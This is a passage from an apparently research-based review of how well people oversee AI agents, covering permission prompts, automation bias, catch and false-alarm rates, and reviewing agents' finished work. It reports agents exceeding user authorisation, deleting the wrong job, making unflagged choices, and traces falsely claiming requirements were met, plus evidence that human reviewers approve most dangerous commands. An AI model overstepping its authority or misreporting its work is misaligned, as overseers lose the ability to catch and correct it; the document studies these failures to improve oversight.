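The people with assistance agreed with Sonnet more than those without it, whether or not Sonnet was right, and corrected little more than half as many of its mistakes. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the screen was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the preference items.

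The other form of assistance is a clearer warning against relying on average accuracy. Gemini split each task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The higher average is an improvement for someone who just wants good answers, but the drop is a serious loss when the reviewer's job is to catch Gemini's mistakes.

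Shi and colleagues do not claim that assistance caused these changes. They collected each condition in a separate study, and their records do not show that they assigned people to conditions at random. The averages also combine very different results. The candidate answers raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the bias items and lowered it by 26.3 points on the factual ones. On two of the datasets, including the factual one, the models the researchers scored could search the web but the models giving advice could not, so the items that "Sonnet got wrong" are not always the items on which people received bad advice.

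The decline was smaller in the robot tasks, which avoid that last problem. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with the smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate therefore both fell, as they would if assistance had raised people's threshold for objecting.

Unequal numbers of reviewers can also distort the comparison between conditions, as Shi and colleagues found. Some early factual items had about seven answers per question from people working alone but only about three from people with assistance. A majority vote of seven people is more accurate than a majority vote of three, so working alone looked better than it was, and the researchers had to remove the early data. Such comparisons need the same number of reviewers per item in every condition.

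### When people and AI do better together

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts decisions into eight patterns to explain when complementarity occurs. The patterns depend on whether the person's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision are each right or wrong. When the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, the person either corrects the AI or abandons their correct judgement. Abandoning it is the pattern most typical of automation bias. The person and the AI together do better than the AI alone only if the person corrects the AI's errors more often than they replace its correct outputs with wrong decisions.

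Automation bias therefore does not rule out complementarity, as long as the person and the AI err on sufficiently different cases. In seven clinical case studies, though, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap". When the AI is much more accurate than the person, the person may correct it less, and the two together may do no better than the AI alone.

The best-known evidence on how often complementarity occurs is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference in performance between these conditions as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a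 correction for small samples.

On average, the combination did better than the human alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human and the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when the human was stronger than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the contrast using the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, a hypothesis their analysis did not test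 directly. If they are right, a reviewer who could not do the agent's job would also be poorly placed to tell when the agent has done it badly.

The average is a poor guide to any particular oversight system, because about 98% of the variation in results reflected differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as they do when approving or rejecting an action. Later papers have also qualified the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should test whether people can learn from working with an AI, since without learning they cannot adapt how they use it.

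In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI, covering almost entirely different studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, and it comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments because most researchers never measured the AI alone. The team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so individual results may contain errors.

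The comparison with a human working alone matters little to an organisation that has already decided to use an agent. It needs to know whether the agent does better with a reviewer than without one, which most of these 451 experiments cannot show. Both meta-analyses also mostly compare average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that a person may still be worth including when they prevent rare but very damaging errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. Preventing such errors is the usual reason for having someone supervise an agent, so a negative *g* does not by itself show that a reviewer is useless.

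Complementarity may also be easier to achieve when people and models don't review each other's work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people's diagnoses with those of AI models were more accurate than doctors alone or models alone, because people and models made systematically different errors. This suggests that a reviewer should form a view before seeing the agent's answer, which is practical for a diagnosis but much less so for code that took the agent an hour to write.

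### Time and cost per fault caught

Two reviewers with the same catch rate may need very different amounts of time, and Vaccaro and colleagues urge researchers to report completion time, financial cost and the consequences of different errors. The simplest way to combine them is the cost per fault caught:

cost per fault caught = [cost of one review + (1 − *p*) × *F* × cost of one false alarm] / (*p* × *H*).

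Suppose an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, each review takes 30 seconds, each false alarm wastes five minutes, and one action in 1,000 contains a fault. Maya has to review about 1,670 actions for every fault she catches, which takes nearly 14 hours. She also raises about 83 false alarms, which waste another seven hours. Each catch costs about $2,080. This assumes she still catches 60% of faults when they are that rare, which may well be too high.

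Tom's catches cost about $2,580 each on average, but the extra catches gained by choosing him over Maya cost more. In 100,000 actions, he would catch 24 more faults than she would and raise about 11,000 more false alarms, so each additional catch costs about $3,800. If a typical fault did $3,000 of damage, Maya would be worth paying for, but switching to Tom would cost more than it saved. At $10,000 per fault, the switch would save money.

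Taking longer does not guarantee better judgement. In Shi and colleagues' data, large increases in completion time did not consistently improve accuracy. On one item, three people working alone took 27 to 80 seconds and all answered correctly, while three others, whom Gemini led through a series of smaller questions, took 57 to 347 seconds and all answered incorrectly.

When faults are rare, a reviewer spends nearly all of their time on harmless actions. An interface that let Maya review each action in 15 seconds instead of 30 would reduce her cost per catch from about $2,080 to $1,390, provided she still caught as many faults and raised no more false alarms.

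## Experiments on approving an agent's actions one at a time

Permission prompts are common in commercial agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five products from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that four asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time.

### What a permission prompt shows

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before running a command, except for most commands that only read files. It shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command itself ("npm test"), then asks whether to proceed. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, or refuse. Approving is the quickest way to get the agent working again. A refusal normally halts the agent, but if the reviewer adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal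 and continues working.

To answer an approval prompt well, the reviewer has to know what the command will do, and the prompt's text often doesn't show this. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and judged that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. A command that builds a program can also run a script hidden in a component written by a stranger, which may copy the user's login keys. Automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session, contributed to 80 reports, including some of those 31. Because the reports mostly describe things that went wrong, they cannot show how often uninformative prompts mislead people.

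The reviewer also has to know whether the action is what the user wanted. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer could understand the agent's command and still not know whose job it would delete. The software practitioners studied in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about an action's scope and risk, but also about whether it matched their intentions and whether they could undo it.

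Automated checks also have trouble with this. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, Anthropic's check missed 17% (95% interval about 9% to 30%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest experiment on permission prompts in August 2026, when it made the automated check the default on most plans. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured.

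Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The automated check judged the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% interval about 11.6% to 15.8%). The check blocked 937, or 89% (about 87% to 91%). Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

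| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The six commands that the testers caught and the check missed matter most to a company that already uses an automated check and is deciding whether to keep a human reviewer too. Stopping every command that either the tester or the check flagged would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of its misses instead of six.

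Testers also blocked less as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

The obvious explanation is approval fatigue. Michael and Roesner cite older research in which people granted too many permissions when prompts overwhelmed them. But someone who has answered 50 harmless prompts may also relax without being tired, because they have good evidence that the next one will be harmless.

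Anthropic also does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If the command always appeared after 40 minutes, testers who clicked through quickly would have answered more prompts by then than those who read each one. The group with 50 or more prompts would therefore contain a higher share of careless people, and its catch rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had declined. Randomising the number of prompts before the command would remove this problem. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in the catch rate is a difference between groups of people, not a measure of how anyone's attention changed over a session. Anthropic also gives no group sizes. If the group with 50 or more prompts had 100 people, its 5% catch rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%.

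### How much weight the 13.6% can bear

The most serious omission is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that the testers rejected. Without it, nobody can calculate *d′*, which measures how well the testers told dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, *d′* would be about 0.8, meaning they could tell the difference to some extent but rarely objected. At 0.5%, *d′* would be about 1.5. At 13.6%, it would be zero, meaning they did no better than rejecting commands at random. Telling testers to object more readily would help in the first two cases but not in the last.

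Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the automated check in this experiment either. An earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, so the check probably did not reach 89% by blocking nearly everything.

Several features of the study could have made the human catch rate too low. The testers had no stake in the project and lost nothing by approving a bad command. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that deleting files in a test environment hurts nobody, but their approval would still have been counted as a miss. They were less familiar with the files than an engineer would be with their own work. And if they saw the coding task as their job, they would have seen each refusal as a delay.

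Other features could have made it too high. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many of the incidents in Anthropic's log looked like sensible steps towards the user's goal. A command swapped into an unrelated moment may also stand out more than one that follows from the agent's previous steps. Most engineers probably don't see a dangerous command in every session, so the testers had more reason to be suspicious than people do at work.

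It is hard to say which set of effects was stronger. The testers' expertise is also unclear, because they are "paid professional testers" in the article but "paid developers" in the caption to Anthropic's chart.

Showing each tester only one dangerous command kept them from becoming suspicious, but it also hid how much people differed. The same result could occur if one tester in seven would catch nearly every dangerous command and the rest would catch none, or if everyone would catch about one in seven. A company could gain a great deal from finding the careful people and giving them the job in the first case, but selection would achieve nothing in the second.

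Finally, Anthropic sells both the agent and the check, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. An outside vendor recorded a simple yes or no, which leaves little room for generous scoring. There is more room for bias in the choice of commands, which Anthropic has not explained. If it drew on the kinds of danger that its check is designed to block, the 89% overstates how well the check works.

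Even so, a moderate bias in the commands could not reverse a result as lopsided as 800 to 6, and the company's separate comparison of production sessions also favoured the check. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary clicking through prompts is a weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence about careful review, because no group had a reason to be careful. Anthropic conceded in an earlier article that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression".

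### A higher catch rate with plain-language prompts

People did far better in a smaller experiment that measured both rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated personal assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

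The 34 people who answered a prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions (the catch rate) and 5.9% of the required ones (the false-alarm rate). These rates are very close to Maya's in the earlier example and correspond to a *d′* of about 1.8. The participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

These participants had no real stakes either, so a lack of stakes probably doesn't fully explain Anthropic's 13.6%. The prompts in Yan's study described each action in ordinary words, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Sessions took about 11 minutes, and supervising was the participants' only job. Nearly 40% of the actions were excessive, so suspicion was often justified. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor helped.

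The catch rate also depends on which actions count as faults. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Many participants probably thought the call was helpful. If the call is excluded, the catch rate rises from 60% to 68%.

Yan also tried two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one, used with 44 participants, a model approved eight actions itself and passed on the other ten, which were three harmless actions and all seven excessive ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no more than those who answered all 18 prompts, so removing harmless prompts did not make people better at judging the rest in this short session.

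Another 35 participants set rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask first or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they saw, including 24 of 56 that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Overall, the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who answered every prompt. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the gap was similar among the participants originally assigned at random. All three groups reported feeling in control, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor measure of how many excessive actions they catch.

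### Why approval rates do not measure the quality of review

Records from real use are easier to collect than experimental results. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but neither figure measures how many mistakes users catch.

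Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who stops every dangerous command and rejects 2.9% of the harmless ones will approve about 97% of all commands, and so will a reviewer who approves every dangerous command and rejects 3% of the harmless ones. Some refusals may have nothing to do with danger, since users can also refuse a command when they want to redirect the agent.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out commands that triggered no prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. The remaining prompts are riskier than average if people mainly turn them off for routine commands, and the remaining reviewers are more careful than average if the least careful people turn off all prompts. An earlier Anthropic article reported an approval rate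 of 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that users have become less careful, or only that the mix of users and commands has changed.

Rejecting a plan means something different from refusing a command. Anthropic's documentation gives the option as "No, keep planning", after which the user tells the agent what to change. A user who sends back a safe plan because they prefer another design therefore counts as rejecting it. Plans are also easier to question than commands because they describe the whole task and are easy to change before the agent has edited anything. To find out whether people catch mistakes in plans, researchers would have to plant some and count how many users object.

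### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested people who watched an agent work instead of approving each action. The agent used websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices against their own interests, such as an already ticked box to share the user's data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, and recruited 22 people through social media and word of mouth.

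Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and conditions and did not mention dark patterns beforehand. In the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator at work. They could pause it, let it play to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement.

Across the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their figures the rate rose in ten tasks, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two.

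Much of the improvement may also have come from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a human participant, it avoided 11 of the patterns unaided and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, supervisors could avoid those 11 patterns simply by letting the video play. Their average on them was 98%. The remaining five are a better test of the reviewer:

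| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

On average, supervision raised avoidance of these five patterns from 33% to 54%. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, so the fall for registration is from four people out of ten to three out of twelve. The gains on default settings and confusing questions are larger, and suggest that an agent can help a person notice a trap by stopping at the right moment.

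Supervisors also avoided some traps through general caution. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them even when they had not spotted the manipulation, but it left the task unfinished. The avoidance rates do not show how many of the abandoned tasks people could have completed safely, so this study, like Anthropic's, measures what reviewers stopped but not the downside of their caution.

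Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. Eight of the 22 participants described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions on the website, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice. Participants were happy to hand over routine steps but wanted to make decisions about money and preferences themselves, and disliked it when the agent chose among several reasonable options without asking.

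The recordings limit what the study can show about live supervision, because participants could not redirect the agent and had only fictional personal details to protect. But reviewers' attention could easily narrow in the same way when they answer permission prompts, which also show the action the agent has chosen and none of the alternatives. One participant in the study accepted the rubbish bags Operator had picked, and realised only on returning to the website that they might be too small.

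## Experiments on checking an agent's finished work

A reviewer who checks finished work has more time than one who answers permission prompts, but nothing shows where a mistake might be. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a researcher who leaves an agent overnight to find out why asking a model to reason step by step improves its accuracy on some tests but not others. By morning the agent has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. It has also dropped four of the six families of models it was studying and adopted a scoring rule that discarded partly correct answers. Either choice could undermine the findings, and the researcher could read them without learning about either choice.

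The reviewer therefore has to reconstruct what the agent did and decide what would count as an error. Asking the agent to explain itself helps only partly, because the reviewer has to know what to ask about. Researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed said they spent half an hour to more than two hours making sense of a typical run.

Suh and colleagues built an interface that displays an agent's run as a branching tree of decisions. The 14 people who tried it reported that they understood the agent's decisions better, and with less effort, than with an ordinary chat window. These are self-reports, and people who feel they understand a run may still miss its errors.

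### Three studies of a browser agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser and leaves a trace of written steps and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all of them employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to run at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list a website's tuna appetisers in a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could change the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, one of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

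The errors were small but changed the answer. In six aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct figure. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed two.

It was not always clear what counted as an error. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. One of them also saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes, but considered that good enough. A researcher who scored this as a missed error would be mistaking a difference in standards for a lapse of attention.

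For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. Flowchart showed the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows. Citation gave a short written justification, with its claims linked to screenshots. Specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. With each design, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one.

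| Summary design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

This ranking is weak evidence because each design was tested on different tasks, and one design may have had errors that were easier to spot. The gap between Flowchart and Specification is six verdicts (9 of 23 correct versus 15 of 23). Participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative. The most common was that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that it misread the page.

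The final interface kept the requirements and assumptions, and linked each one to the relevant trace lines and screenshots. In the third study, 12 new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

### What twelve people can establish

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report percentages and averages, from which the underlying counts follow:

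| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing one (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures them in standard deviations. Participants who caught a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new interface. Their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so the difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, or −0.65 after correcting for small samples. The researchers use the convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

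Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% (*g* = 0.18), which is two more correct verdicts out of 48. Both came from people no longer rejecting correct answers, so the share of errors they caught did not change. Their confidence when they missed an error rose by more than a point (*g* = 0.85), so an organisation that adopted this interface because its users were confident would have been misled.

A study of twelve people can reveal problems with an interface, but it is too small to establish how large the interface's effects are. The observed catch rates were identical, but with only 24 wrong answers per interface, the true rates could differ by nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The 95% interval for the time saved on caught errors, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, and the average saving across all answers was only 12 seconds. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes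 zero. The researchers also compared several subgroups, so one could show a striking difference by chance.

Confidence may have risen because participants saw the agent's mistaken claims twice, the second time with a green tick. When the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the researchers ticked that requirement in the summary, because software that generated the summary from the trace would have done the same. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

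### Where a hidden defect gets past the reviewer

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what reviewers did between receiving an agent's work and accepting it. All 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves as intermediate. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a defect that the automatic tests missed, and one failed the tests, with a comment that pointed to the problem. Participants had to pass the tests before handing over their work, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

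One function, which calculated a gym member's balance from charges and refunds, had a silent defect. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would give a balance above zero. A reviewer could also find the defect by reading the code.

Two participants' last tasks had no usable outcome, one of them a silent-defect task, which left 71 cases of silent defects. The researchers traced each case through the stages of a successful review:

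| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Both rounds (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Resolved it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without passing through all of these stages, which brings the total to 28, or 39%.

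The participants' main difficulty was deciding what to check. Of the 43 defects that got through, 29 did so because the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. In six of these cases, the participant relied on the required tests alone. In the other 23, the participant did only generic extra checks, such as asking the agent to check its own solution. In another five cases, the participant examined a sensible risk unrelated to the defect. In five more, the participant had the revealing evidence in front of them but did not recognise it, and in the remaining four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

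The share of defects resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three solutions. They did not check more often in the second round, but 19 of the 20 who produced evidence of a defect recognised it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement. One participant said that an unexpected failure in the first round "made me think there might be a trap". Engineers rarely learn so quickly what they missed, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary review.

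A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct function came in between. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure, so this is a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

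The choice of defects mattered at least as much. Nine of 12 participants caught the refund error, but only one of 12 caught an error in a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. With a different set of defects, the catch rate could easily have been 20% or 60%.

### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things people might mean by good oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully reviewers think they evaluated the work, which the researchers measured through ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what reviewers visibly do to check the work, such as reading code, returning to the requirements or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

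In this experiment, participants did some extra checking in 92% of the silent-defect cases but resolved the defect in only 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that audits its reviewers by counting the tests they run, or by asking how sure they are, could conclude that oversight is working while most hidden defects get through.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. However, they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

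Participants also spent longer on the defects they resolved (10.8 minutes) than on those they did not (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so requiring reviewers to spend ten minutes on each function might achieve little. Participants who resolved a defect also spent a larger share of their time without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that treats a pause in typing as a sign of inattention could therefore flag the most careful reviewers. Eye movements and heart measurements did not differ reliably between successful and failed attempts.

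The paper does not report how often participants wrongly flagged correct functions as defective, so it cannot show whether those who caught more defects also distrusted more good code.

### Judging one line at a time

An experiment in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides both rates for a much smaller piece of AI-written code. In it, 86 Python programmers judged whether assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error when a function's result lacks a property it should have. Participants saw a short function, a description of its purpose and one assertion. They did not have to reconstruct a long trace, and they knew exactly what question to answer.

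Participants still caught only 49.0% of the incorrect assertions, and they wrongly rejected 26.1% of the correct ones. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.6, far below the 1.9 of Maya, the imaginary reviewer in the earlier example. Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right. They took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

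The hardest case was a function that returns the elements two lists share, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion did not remove duplicates in its own calculation, so it would have raised an error on some correct results. Only 10% of those who saw it spotted the problem. Ten programmers who later talked through similar problems often compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This works well when the assertion omits a requirement, but less well when it appears to include every requirement and its logic is wrong.

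Kaufman and colleagues predicted that explanations in plain English would help, but they did not. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked, participants were less accurate than with a complete explanation but more confident than with none. The ticks in Magentic-UI likewise made participants more confident without improving their judgments. The assertions came from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and half of them were incorrect, so the 49% is not an estimate for current coding agents, whose errors may be rarer and harder to see.

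A label saying that AI helped write the code also does not seem to make reviewers more critical. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. The AI label had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings or the number of comments they left, but they rated the same code slightly worse when the label said its author was junior. Almost all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, and some may not have noticed the label. Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found, but some engineers left no comments on faulty code until the researchers required them to comment.

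### Fixed questions and cited evidence

Interfaces have produced larger gains in studies that told people what to look for. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, gave 20 people multiple-choice questions about coding agents' traces, such as where an error had occurred. Participants answered 95% correctly with a diagram of the trace and 76% with plain logs, and took less than half as long with the diagram. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, found a similar improvement, from 80% to 93%, among eight people whose questions came with guidance on where to look. People who are asked where an error occurred already know that there is one. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had no such help, and most of their failures came before they found the right thing to examine.

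The most favourable result comes from a legal task with fixed criteria. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a US court can grant a default judgment to the company that sued, but court staff must first check that the company's documents meet the legal requirements. Staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, and 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

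The researchers then built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each of seven requirements and cites passages from the case files. They randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

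In the combined published results for all seven requirements, the catch rate rose from about 75% without the assistant to 84% with it, and the false-alarm rate fell from about 11% to 6%. Because both rates improved, the assistant must have helped people tell defective filings from sound ones, rather than just changing how readily they objected. The evidence on catches is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because the sample contained only 89 defects and six of the eight additional catches concerned a single requirement, that the company must not ask for more than it had claimed in its original complaint.

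This task differed from the Microsoft studies in two ways. The requirements came from law and court procedure, so reviewers did not have to work out for themselves what counted as an error. The software also discarded any quotation it could not find in the original filing, so reviewers could check a recommendation against evidence that the AI had not written. In the Microsoft interface, the ticks repeated the agent's own account of its work.

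The experiment cannot show how much the list of requirements or the citations contributed. Both groups used the same list, so it cannot explain the difference between them, and no group received recommendations without citations. The assistant's own accuracy may explain most of the gain. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, compared with 88% for students working alone and 94% for students using it. A student who copied every recommendation would have done almost as well as the assisted group. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that unassisted students would have avoided.

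A software company could imitate the court by writing down its requirements before the agent starts and linking each one to a test result. This would probably help with the refund error, because it is obvious how to test a requirement to subtract refunds. It would help less with the timetable error, because someone would first have to think of testing two classes that meet at exactly the same minute.

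## Time pressure, workload and rare faults

The law students who checked default judgments had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four. Staff also review far more than 12 cases and keep doing it week after week. Four features of real work can lower a reviewer's catch rate, each in its own way:

| Condition | Example | Why the reviewer misses more |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline on each decision | Ten seconds to answer a prompt | There is less time to gather evidence, so the agent's suggestion carries more weight |
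| The number of decisions | 400 prompts in a day | Nobody can read them all properly, so the reviewer skims or skips some |
| Time on watch | The third hour of following a trace | Attention drifts |
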